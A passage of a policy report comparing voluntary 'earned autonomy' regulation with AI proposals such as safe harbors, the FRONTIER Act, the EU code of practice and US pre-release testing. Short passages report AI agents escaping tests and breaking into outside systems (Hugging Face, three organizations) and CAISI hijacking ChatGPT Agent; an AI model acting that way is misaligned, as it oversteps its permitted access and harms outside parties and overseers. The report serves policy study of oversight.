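Party politics does not explain it well either. A Democratic administration created Performance Track, and EPA could say in the Bush years that every administrator since the launch had strongly supported it. The Obama administration then closed it while keeping VPP, which dated from the Reagan years. Obama's officials did not object to voluntary programs in general, since EPA started one for corporate climate leadership in 2012. The views of particular officials probably mattered more. Lisa Jackson had dismissed Performance Track before taking over EPA, whereas OSHA's leaders praised VPP. In ISHN's *Deputy assistant secretary testifies on OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs*, one of them describes being "extremely impressed"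 by the safety programs at member sites.

Budget pressure helps explain when Performance Track closed, because the House had just voted to cut its funding. But cost did not end VPP, even though OSHA spent about 28% of its budget on voluntary programs of all kinds in 2003.

Bad press alone was not enough to end a program. VPP arguably had worse coverage than Performance Track. In 2011 the Center for Public Integrity reported that about 80 workers had died in accidents at member sites since 2000, and a public television documentary made similar criticisms. OSHA responded with reforms and kept the program.

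Organized members are a more promising explanation. By 2014, VPP's association had more than 1,000 member sites in the program, annual revenue of over $2.5 million and a conference that drew about 2,500 people. The same OSHA official told Congress about many meetings with its board and members. Performance Track had an association too, but its members had less time to grow attached to the program and, by their own account, cared little about the regulatory relief they stood to lose. This explanation fits both outcomes, although nobody has tested it.

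VPP may also have benefited from growing slowly. It had about 100 sites after ten years and took almost 18 years to reach 500, so it was well established before GAO and the press examined it closely. Performance Track faced the same scrutiny within its first decade. At least 15 states kept their own versions after EPA closed Performance Track, which suggests that the closure depended partly on circumstances in Washington.

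Pre-Cert is easier to explain, because the legal obstacles would probably have stopped it even without the senators' objections.

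## Proposals to trade verified AI safety practice for legal relief

EPA, OSHA and FDA could offer companies fewer inspections or shorter reviews because those companies already faced both. Frontier developers in the United States face few federal checks that could be relaxed, but they do face lawsuits and a growing number of state laws, so AI proposals mostly offer relief from those. The main frontier-safety bill in Congress would instead require outside verification for the largest developers and give them no reward for passing.

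### Protection from lawsuits

Ball published the fullest version of this trade in April 2025. It works as follows:

1. A legislature creates a commission, which licenses private bodies that have technical and legal expertise and are independent of the industry.
2. Each private body publishes its own standards for safety and security.
3. A developer that wants certification chooses one of these bodies. Joining is voluntary.
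4. The body certifies the developer if it meets the standards, and audits it once a year.
5. The certified developer gains a safe harbor. People harmed by someone else's misuse of its models cannot sue it in tort, the branch of law that covers injuries and damage.
6. The developer loses this protection if the private body finds that it has stopped complying, or if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
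7. The commission audits the private bodies and can revoke the license of one that ignored violations.

If a criminal used a certified developer's model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital could sue the criminal but not the developer. If the model instead escaped from the developer's test and broke in by itself, the hospital could still sue the developer.

Ball argues that the law already treats other basic technologies this way. For example, victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company. Lawsuits would also leave judges and juries with no special knowledge of AI to set the first real safety standards for it. Injured people also tend to sue whichever company has the most money. By most estimates, only about half of the money awarded in tort cases reaches the victims, compared with about 85% under the federal program for vaccine injuries.

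The vaccine program replaced most lawsuits with a fund that pays injured people, but Ball's proposal would remove the lawsuit without creating a fund. The hospital could then recover its losses only from the criminal, who may have no money or be impossible to find.

A safe harbor also changes which precautions a developer has a financial reason to take. Suppose a safeguard costs $30 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $1 billion misuse disaster from 5% to 1%. A developer that had to pay for all the damage would save $40 million a year on average, so it would buy the safeguard. A certified developer, shielded from liability, would save nothing and would buy it only if the private body's standards required it. But if lawsuits succeeded only one time in four, an uncertified developer would save $10 million and would not buy it either. The case for the trade therefore depends on whether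 private standards would lead developers to take more precautions than the threat of lawsuits does now, and nobody has evidence on that yet.

Adverse selection works differently here than it did in EPA's program. If certification costs $20 million a year, a developer that expects to lose $5 million a year in misuse lawsuits will stay out, and one that expects to lose $100 million will join. Joining subjects the riskier company to a yearly audit it would not otherwise face. That could be good if the standards are strict enough to change how the company behaves. If they are lax, the company most likely to cause harm will have paid to avoid lawsuits without changing its behavior.

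### Guarding against lax certifiers

Developers who can choose their certifier have a reason to choose a lenient one. Ball's main safeguard is that when a private certifier loses its license, all of its clients lose their protection from lawsuits. If a lenient certifier overlooks one developer's faults and a disaster follows, its other clients can be sued too, so each developer has a reason to avoid a certifier known to be lax.

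This would work only if developers could see how a certifier treats its other clients, and audits of those clients would presumably contain trade secrets. The commission would also have to be willing to revoke a certifier's license. With five to ten frontier developers and three certifiers, one revocation would strip protection from two or three of the industry's most important companies, some of them blameless. Ball calls the penalty a blunt instrument and intends it for serious misconduct. EPA and OSHA were slow to remove single members for much less, so a commission might well hesitate.

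Ball also suggests milder versions. The safe harbor could stop at a fixed amount of damage, such as $500 million, so that developers could still be sued over the worst disasters. Or courts could presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, and let the injured person try to prove otherwise. Either change would give victims more legal recourse, but strict standards with a smaller reward might attract few developers, just as EPA's program attracted few companies.

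California's SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, used the same idea. The original bill would have had the state attorney general designate private organizations to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would have gained a defense against lawsuits over personal injury or property damage. The bill did not become law in 2025. Ball would prefer a federal law, because a developer protected in California could still be sued under another state's law.

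### Relief from state law

OpenAI proposed a different trade in its March 2025 comments on the White House's planned AI strategy. Developers that worked voluntarily with the federal government would receive legal protections, including an exemption from state rules on the security of frontier models. That August, OpenAI asked California's governor to treat developers as complying with state requirements if they had joined the European Union's code of practice or signed a safety agreement with a federal agency, by which it meant the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing group.

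To qualify for this trade, a developer only has to agree to cooperate. It could sign, perform badly in testing and still be exempt from state law. EPA's 33/50 program was just as easy to enter, but its members got only a certificate.

The argument for the trade is that state laws can duplicate or contradict one another. Daniel King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, warns that contradictory rules could force a company to build separate products for different states. One objection is that most of the legal requirements on developers now come from states. King describes the present federal requirement for oversight as zero. Exempting developers from state law would therefore leave the public relying on federal testing, which would have to be good enough to replace the state rules.

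By 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had each published a blueprint for federal legislation, according to ARI. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, reviewed one framework that would require CAISI to test each model before release. It noted that CAISI could not block a release, and that a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline. The number of models tested before release would therefore depend on CAISI's staffing. If five developers each released four models a year and CAISI could finish twelve evaluations, eight of the twenty models would be released before CAISI had finished testing them.

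ARI would give developers a narrower form of relief. Under its blueprint, meeting a federal requirement would also satisfy a state one only if the federal requirement covered the same conduct and protected the public at least as well. If federal law gave developers 72 hours to report a serious incident and a state gave them 24, they would still have to meet the state's deadline. This would remove duplication without lowering any standard, although developers would still have to keep track of every state that had stricter requirements.

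### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026, with five cosponsors, including the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan. The bill covers developers that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Larger developers have more duties, and each row of the table adds to the duties in the row above it.

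| Tier | Size over the past three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

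Each year, an auditor checks whether the developer has followed its own safety framework. The verifier, an independent verification organization licensed by the Commerce Department, judges whether the framework and the company's practices are good enough. It can see unredacted records and interview staff, and it also examines models the company uses only internally.

Under the bill's unusual definition of "good enough," a developer must reduce catastrophic risk until a model's expected benefits outweigh the risk that remains. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable chance that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A verifier would therefore have to estimate both the chance that a model helps someone build a biological weapon and the value of the medicines it might help discover. Two competent verifiers could reach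 opposite conclusions about the same model, and a developer would naturally prefer the verifier who expected greater benefits.

#### What happens after a bad report

The verifier sends its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot soften it first. The developer has 14 days to describe how it will fix any problems. The verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether the fixes are adequate, and that opinion also goes to the government. The developer must publish a redacted version of the original report.

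The bill allows fines of up to $1 million a day for a very large developer that fails to hire a verifier, denies it access or does not respond to its findings. For a company just above the revenue threshold, a year of maximum fines would be about a fifth of its annual revenue. But the bill sets no specific fine for failing the assessment, and it leaves the Commerce Department to decide in later regulations when a developer must make corrections.

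The strongest consequence, suspending a model, applies only in an emergency. If the verifier concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model's development or use for up to 45 days at first, then for renewable 90-day periods. Violating the order can cost $10 million a day. The Secretary can also issue an order without a verifier's warning, and against any frontier developer, including one too small to need a verifier.

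A weakness of the timetable is that very large developers might never be required to have a verifier. Their deadline is one year after the Commerce Department first licenses a verifier with room for clients, and that year would never begin if no suitable organization applied. The yearly audits would still start, but they check only whether a company has kept its own promises.

#### What a developer gains by passing

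Under the bill, a developer that passes the assessment gets no legal relief. It could show a jury a favorable report as evidence that it had been careful, but the jury would not have to accept it. Passing would not earn the developer fewer assessments either. The verifier decides how often to report based on the risks of the developer's models, but must do so at least every six months. This resembles risk-based inspection more than earned autonomy.

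The bill would give every AI developer relief from state law, verified or not. States could not impose new duties on developers concerning disclosure, outside auditing or incident reporting for catastrophic risks. They could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and apply general laws, presumably including personal injury law. The word "new" leaves it somewhat unclear whether existing state statutes would still apply.

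Frontier developers would also benefit, regardless of their record, because the emergency procedure would become the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. According to ARI, officials now block releases on unstated criteria. Under the procedure, they would have to give written reasons and face review in court.

The bill's immunity covers the verifiers. Nobody could sue a licensed verifier over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, except for a death or serious injury caused by its willful misconduct. Few organizations would want to assess these models if one mistake could bankrupt them. ARI accepts that limited protection might help a new market form while government examiners are checking the same developers, but it wants verifiers to be liable for their own negligence once the public depends on them.

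#### Support and loopholes

King calls the bill "the most promising legislative proposal to date" for governing these risks. He likes that it leaves technical standards out of the statute, since they would soon be out of date, and that it reserves the most demanding checks for the largest companies. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he had judged an earlier draft harmful on balance. The sponsors narrowed that draft's limits on state law after more than 200 state legislators from 42 states opposed them.

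King also points out two loopholes. A company must exceed both the revenue and the spending threshold to count as very large, so one that spent $15 billion on research before selling anything would escape the verifier. And the Commerce Department could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, even if better methods let companies build equally dangerous models with less computing.

King reports that the bill has gone to two House committees. It will expire when the current Congress ends in early January, unless both chambers pass it first. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats will then control the House and the Senate. Any new version will therefore need their support.

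### Plans that make safety a duty

ARI's blueprint rejects a trade more explicitly. No examination result would give a developer immunity, a safe harbor or a presumption in its favor. The blueprint covers companies that have trained a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. At first, government examiners would do all the work, with one team testing models and another watching each company's safety practices, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks.

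Private verifiers would come in later, one type of risk at a time, and only where the government had confirmed that enough good ones existed. They would check whether a developer was following its framework, but only the government would decide whether the framework was adequate, a judgment the FRONTIER Act gives to private verifiers.

Supporters of private verification doubt that government can do it well. Ball expects specialized private bodies to understand developers better than a central regulator would. ARI replies that government can build the expertise but may eventually have too many examinations to do. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent while there are only about five leading developers. The NRC's resident inspectors offer some support for government assessment, but the NRC does not compete for staff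 with companies that pay as well as AI developers.

Anthropic (2026) takes a similar position on rewards in a framework published in June, which holds that complying with federal rules should not by itself give a developer immunity, a safe harbor or a presumption against liability. The framework would require independent evaluation and give the government legal power to block dangerous releases. According to Quartz (2026), it would cover companies that trained a model with more than 10^25 operations and either earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research. Because a company would need to meet only one of the two financial thresholds, the framework would close the first of King's loopholes.

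In October, Politico published a draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had shown to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, wrote that the draft would arguably make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Anthropic said the draft reflected its June framework, but it agreed to revise part of the draft after the criticism (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

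A month later, Anthropic's chief executive proposed tougher legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The laws would require risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and evaluators who work inside each company. They would also limit how fast companies can use AI to build better AI, with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps develop the next one. None of the proposal's five principles rewards good behavior. The evaluators would resemble the NRC's resident inspectors. Anthropic has already begun working with some evaluators voluntarily.

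Amodei expects careful companies to benefit through the market. He says Anthropic's safety practices attract recruits, and rival companies copy those practices once they start losing candidates. His evidence is his own experience of hiring. Performance Track also relied on recognition, but most outsiders barely knew about it. Recognition may work better for AI because AI safety gets far more publicity and a few hundred researchers matter a great deal to each developer.

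Some critics distrust any plan that comes from a leading developer. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's previous essay, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to go public. A company in the lead may benefit from rules that keep every developer in its current position. That is a good reason to check who gains from each provision, but it does not show that the provisions are wrong. Two of Amodei's rivals, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, responded favorably to the same essay. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) reported that the November plan was received less favorably outside Anthropic than the earlier essay.

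### When developers choose and pay their verifiers

Verification is only useful if verifiers report what they find. The best evidence on this comes from a pollution control experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Gujarat already required many industrial plants to hire an outside auditor each year to measure their pollution. The plants chose their auditors and paid them. For two years, the researchers worked with the state regulator on 473 plants, about half of which they picked at random for a new system. They changed several things at once:

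- The regulator assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in their smoke, when the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

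Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly under the new one. This suggests that the problem was the incentives rather than a few dishonest people. But the researchers changed everything together, so the results cannot show how much each part contributed. A government that copied only the central fund might see much less improvement.

The FRONTIER Act bars developers from tying an auditor's pay to the results. That rule is sensible but doesn't solve the main problem, because a developer can pay this year's fee in full and hire a different auditor next year. The bill leaves the rules on funding and conflicts of interest for licensed verifiers to later regulations, but each developer chooses its own verifier.

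King thinks competition will raise quality, because no developer wants a verifier with a reputation for being slow or incompetent. But developers may also avoid a verifier with a reputation for being strict, so King's other safeguard, the threat of losing the license, has to outweigh the pressure to be lenient. Suppose a verifier expects $10 million in future profit from each of two clients and finds a serious weakness at one of them. If it reports the weakness, it has a 30% chance of losing that client, for an expected loss of $3 million. If it stays quiet, it risks losing a license worth $20 million. Financially, it should report only if staying quiet carries more than a 15% chance of losing the license. Disasters are rare, so without other checks the chance could be much lower.

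The bill includes other checks. An official at the verifier must sign each report and certify that it leaves out nothing important. If a client's model fails, the verifier keeps its license if it had warned of the problem and recommended adequate corrections, which gives it a reason to put its doubts in writing. The Commerce Department can also order another assessment at any time to check the findings. This power is the closest of the three to Gujarat's repeated measurements, but the department would not have to use it on any fixed share of reports.

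| Arrangement | Required? | Who chooses the verifier | Who pays | What the developer gains by passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's proposal | No | Developer | Probably the developer | Protection from misuse lawsuits |
| FRONTIER Act | For the largest | Developer | Probably the developer | Nothing |
| ARI's blueprint, final phase | Yes | Developer chooses one, government assigns another | Developer, through a government-run fund | Equivalent state rules count as met |
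| Gujarat's experimental system | Yes | Regulator, at random | Central fund | Nothing |

ARI's blueprint is the closest of the three AI proposals to the Gujarat system. In its final phase, two verifiers would examine each type of risk at each developer, and a review would follow if their findings differed markedly. A verifier chosen by the developer would therefore know that another, unfamiliar verifier was checking the same work. The government would still do some examinations itself, and verifiers would have to rotate.

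ARI would also cap the share of a verifier's income that can come from one developer, which is harder to arrange in such a small industry. With a cap of 25%, a verifier with no other business would need at least four clients, and there are only about five leading developers, so every verifier would work for nearly all of them. A strict verifier could then afford to lose one client, but it could also carry one company's secrets to its rivals, and a blind spot in its methods could affect the whole industry.

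Gujarat's reform also had the advantage that engineers could remeasure a chimney's smoke to see whether the auditor had told the truth. If two AI verifiers disagree about whether a safety framework is adequate, there may be no such measurement to settle the matter.

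## The EU code of practice and US pre-release review

The European Union and the United States already reward AI developers for cooperating. A developer that signs the EU's code of practice gets simpler enforcement of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. In the United States, several developers let government scientists test their models before release, and since June 2026 federal officials have also influenced when some models come out. Developers benefit from sharing information even if it isn't reassuring, but neither government has published a rule that gives them lighter review for a good safety record.

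### What a developer signs in the EU

Since August 2, 2025, EU law has required developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or acting outside human control. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. It does not specify most of the methods for assessing and reducing these risks.

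The code of practice supplies them. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and more than 1,400 participants took part, according to the European Commission, which published the code on July 10, 2025. Any developer of a general-purpose model can use the chapters on transparency and copyright. The safety and security chapter is for the few developers whose models may pose systemic risks. It contains ten commitments, and the main ones require a developer to:

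- write a safety framework and send it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules
- assess each model for at least four dangers: mass-casualty weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation
- decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and hold the model back if it is not
- protect the model from misuse and theft
- give the AI Office a safety report on each model around the time of its release
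- report serious incidents, within two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

Outside evaluators must also test the model unless the developer either searched for qualified evaluators and found none, or has a new model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an accepted reference model. To use the second exception, the developer must show that the new model scores no higher than the reference model on the relevant tests and has no known difference that could foreseeably raise the risk.

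That exception is the closest the code comes to earned autonomy, since an earlier assessment can lead to a lighter check later. But it depends on the model, not the developer's record, so even a developer with an excellent record can't use it for a stronger model. This fits the FDA's finding that appraising a company could not replace reviewing its product. The exception therefore rarely helps with a frontier developer's newest flagship, which is usually more capable than any earlier model.

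Under the code, each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. The AI Office can question those criteria, but two signatories could both follow the code and accept different levels of risk.

### What a signature buys

The Commission promised signatories a simpler way to show that they comply with the law, and it has described what happens to developers that don't sign.

| | Signatory | Developer that has not signed |
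|---|---|---|
| Showing compliance | Follow the code | Explain its own measures, for instance by comparing them with the code |
| Focus of enforcement | Whether it follows the code | Whether its own measures satisfy the law |
| Requests for information and model access | The usual number | Possibly more, throughout the model's life |
| First year, to August 2026 | Good faith presumed if it had not yet carried out every commitment | No such promise |

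The European Commission's *General FAQ* justifies the extra requests on the grounds that the AI Office will understand less about how these developers comply. This is a sensible reason to ask them more questions, but it has nothing to do with how safe they are. A secretive company with strong safeguards would be harder to supervise than a signatory that openly described weak ones, so it would get more requests.

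A developer joins the EU code of practice by emailing a form signed by a senior executive, but the form does not test the company's record. Coglianese and Nash found no EPA program that offered high benefits for a low entry requirement. The code mostly fits that pattern, because signatories keep all their legal obligations and benefit mainly from less paperwork and uncertainty.

Fines might be the exception. The maximum is 3% of a developer's worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the law requires the Commission to consider commitments under the code when setting the amount. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect smaller fines. For a developer with yearly revenue of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, so a 10% reduction would be worth up to €60 million, more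 than EPA ever had to offer. But a discount on fines invites adverse selection, because it is worth most to a developer that expects to break the law and get caught.

A developer that opts out of a chapter loses the easier route for that chapter's obligations. It can also withdraw from the whole code at any time. The FAQ describes no procedure for expelling a signatory that breaks its commitments, though such a developer would still be subject to the full AI Act and the Commission's powers under it.

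### Who signed

The Commission announced the first signatories on August 1, 2025, and Kroet (2025) counted 26 companies. A later list, in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, has 21. It includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and much smaller firms, but no Chinese developers. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright rules.

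Meta announced on July 18, 2025 that it would not sign the code (MLex, *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice*, 2025). Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, objected that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. The Commission says the code adds no obligations to those already in the law.

These choices are poor evidence of which companies are more careful. Meta's stated objection was legal, and xAI accepted the safety rules but rejected the copyright ones. Nearly every other leading Western developer signed, so a signature also does little to distinguish the best from the rest.

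### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the AI Office could ask developers for information but could not punish them for refusing. Its dealings over Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability alarmed governments in April 2026, illustrate this limit. In May, KFGO reported that a Commission spokesperson said OpenAI had proactively offered access, while talks with Anthropic had not reached that stage. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU sought access to Mythos for months before Anthropic agreed in June. Anthropic had signed the code the previous summer.

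The AI Office's enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026. The office can now demand information, test models, require developers to reduce a risk, impose fines and have a model withdrawn from the market. But in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission called its talks with developers a "first tool of choice" and said it might use the formal powers where talks were not enough.

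The Commission used the mildest of its new powers within weeks. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, describes supervision before then as "very cooperative". The Commission asked how developers protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. The requests may lead to a formal investigation, as The Star explained in *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

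Some developers did not get a request. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that this was because the Commission had already been in very close dialogue with them over the previous months. This is the clearest case of informal relief in either arrangement, but the relief is small, because a company that had answered the questions in meetings is only spared answering them again in writing. Virkkunen did not name the companies, so outsiders can't check whether their answers were adequate.

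#### Signatories with incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI, which had signed the code, disclosed that one of its agents had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where programmers share AI models. Anthropic, also a signatory, then disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organizations during tests. Officials said both companies told the Commission before they told the public, according to a report carried by Euronext.

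The Commission first relied on documents the two companies volunteered, then sent them formal requests because it judged the documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews. By late November it had asked for more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes the questions, which included how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed afterward. So an incident did bring closer attention regardless of status, as it should in an earned autonomy program, but four months after the disclosures the Commission had still only asked questions.

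The AI Act may not cover the incidents. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised this doubt in October. The doubt arises because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, as Uuk (2026) summarizes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. Signatories have promised to manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release. But if the code adds no obligations to the law, as the Commission says, it is unclear whether that promise could support a fine where the law does not apply.

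The AI Office also has few people to check what developers report. It employs more than 140, with over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers pointed out that the most demanding obligations depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify developers' claims, such as those about computing use and test results. OSHA's trouble with misreported injury rates supports their concern.

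### Five developers agree to US testing

The US arrangement began with less legal backing than the EU code. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each signed an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, giving it access to major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025, and it continued testing the two companies' models. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI reached similar agreements in May 2026, bringing the total to five developers.

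These agreements do not exempt developers from any rule, but they provide expert testing, which can be useful. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web and uses accounts on a person's behalf. OpenAI's engineers had first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but CAISI combined them with a way of hijacking the agent and took control about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

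The process did not require developers to have a good record, and they could withdraw from it. CAISI could not stop a release even if it found problems, but other parts of the government showed in June 2026 that they could.

### The order and the June restrictions

Concern about Mythos led the White House to draft an executive order on the most capable models. The Next Web reported that on May 21 President Trump rejected a draft with a mandatory 90-day review, saying it could dull America's lead. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* also gives the 90-day figure but does not call the review mandatory. The order Trump signed, Executive Order 14409, is voluntary and asks for up to 30 days of government access.

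| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 2 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department applies export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public loses access |
| June 26 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request |
| July 8 | Axios reports that the administration has cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch |
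| Early August | The administration reportedly finishes the order's review framework but does not publish it |

The dates after June 2 come from the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The center is a liberal advocacy group and a frequent critic of the administration, but most of these events were public. Anthropic had launched Fable for general use only three days before the export controls, and the company was releasing new versions of both models by November 9.

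Under the order, a model's hacking ability determines whether the review covers it. Federal agencies build a secret set of tests, which the National Security Agency (NSA) administers, as Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) explains. The NSA's director then decides which models count as "covered frontier models", according to Mondaq's *Executive order creates voluntary regulatory regime of frontier AI models*. A model that is unusually good at designing biological viruses but mediocre at hacking could therefore fall outside the review.

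Agencies had until August 1 to design the procedure for developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). They have not published it, so the order is the best public guide to how the review works.

The order's "trusted partners" are organizations that receive a covered model early so that they can use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers get similar tools. They might include a power company, for example. Developers and agencies select the partners together, according to the passage quoted in Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). Despite the similar name, trusted partners are different from trusted developers, because a partner's status does not affect how closely the government reviews the developer that supplied the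 model.

### Whether a good record shortens the review

The order's published terms do not tie the length or depth of a review to the developer's past conduct. Outsiders cannot rule out that an unpublished framework contains such a rule or that officials favor some developers without one, but the known cases give little sign of either.

Anthropic and OpenAI had worked with government testers for longer than anyone else, and the government restricted both of them. OpenAI had previewed its plans and its model's abilities to officials, and it waited 12 days after the limited release for clearance. It's impossible to tell from two cases whether this openness got OpenAI gentler treatment than Anthropic, because the cases differed in other ways. The companies had different models, OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, and Anthropic was also fighting the Defense Department in court over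 a separate dispute about military use of its technology.

If the government did offer shorter reviews, developers would have a strong incentive to seek them. Suppose a developer releases four covered models a year, each new model brings in an extra $5 million a day, and trusted status cuts the review from 30 days to 10. The developer would gain 80 days of sales a year, worth $400 million. A reward this large would probably attract every frontier developer, careful or not, so the program would have to rely much more on its entry test to screen out careless ones.

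### The case for informal cooperation

The best argument for these informal arrangements is that they can cover things the law doesn't. The AI Act exempts testing before release, a stage at which several of this year's incidents happened, yet the Commission learned about two of them because the companies volunteered the information. CAISI's work with OpenAI led to a repair in a day, which formal enforcement would struggle to match. Informal cooperation also suits an agency with 40 safety specialists, because a conversation takes less staff time than an investigation.

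The Commission's experience also suggests that cooperation has limits. OpenAI and Anthropic were willing to report their incidents but did not at first give the AI Office everything it wanted. The AI Office could then insist because it had legal powers.

Secrecy is a more serious problem in the United States than in the EU. There is a good reason to keep the NSA's tests secret, since publishing them could help attackers and would let developers train their models to do well on them. But the government could publish who makes a decision, how long it can take and how a developer can appeal without revealing the tests. The Center for American Progress warns that, without public rules, an administration could quietly give only one political party early access to a model, or clear a favored company's model while blocking a rival's. It presents both abuses as hypothetical.

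The same group suspects that hostility toward Anthropic affected the June export controls, though it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. A published standard would help settle the question, because outsiders could ask whether GPT-5.6 met it and Fable did not. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) also worries that officials could use the review period to extract concessions from developers. Developers close to a planned release would find it hard to refuse.

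Developers can leave either arrangement, but the consequences differ. A company that withdraws from the EU code must still comply with the AI Act and can expect more questions about how it complies. An American developer that stops sharing its models with CAISI breaks no federal law, but the government's response is hard to predict. It might do nothing, or it might use export controls again, as it did when it removed two of Anthropic's models from public use.

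## Whether an AI developer's record can justify lighter oversight

Anyone who wants governments to reward an AI developer's safety record has to show that officials could learn enough from it to justify lighter oversight. The argument for judging developers as organizations is strong, but their records so far are short, mostly self-reported and hard to check.

### The argument for judging the company

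Ball and Ramakrishnan support their case for organization-based regulation by comparing drugs with banking. Drug regulators concentrate on the drug itself, because its maker can rarely make a pill more dangerous once it has left the factory. A bank's safe product can become risky overnight if the bank's procedures fail, so regulators concentrate on the bank. Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI is more like banking, because attackers keep finding new ways to manipulate a model already in use, and the developer has to keep responding.

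Testing a single model would also miss some dangers. A foreign government might steal a poorly guarded training method and use it to build its own powerful models. A developer might combine a skilled agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge with a weaker model that has it. If a developer uses a badly behaved model to build its next one, or to watch for intruders, the harm spreads well beyond the first model.

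These are good reasons to examine the company. With only five to ten developers and few government experts, an agency could get to know each developer and then spend most of its time on the ones that worry it. But Ball and Ramakrishnan do not propose focusing on some developers over others, and their banking comparison is partly an argument against it. If a company's safety can change overnight, officials need to keep watching it. Having so few developers also makes each exemption matter more. OSHA can stop routine visits to one factory and still inspect thousands of others, but an agency that stopped examining one of five developers would miss a fifth of the industry.

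### How far developers have kept their own rules

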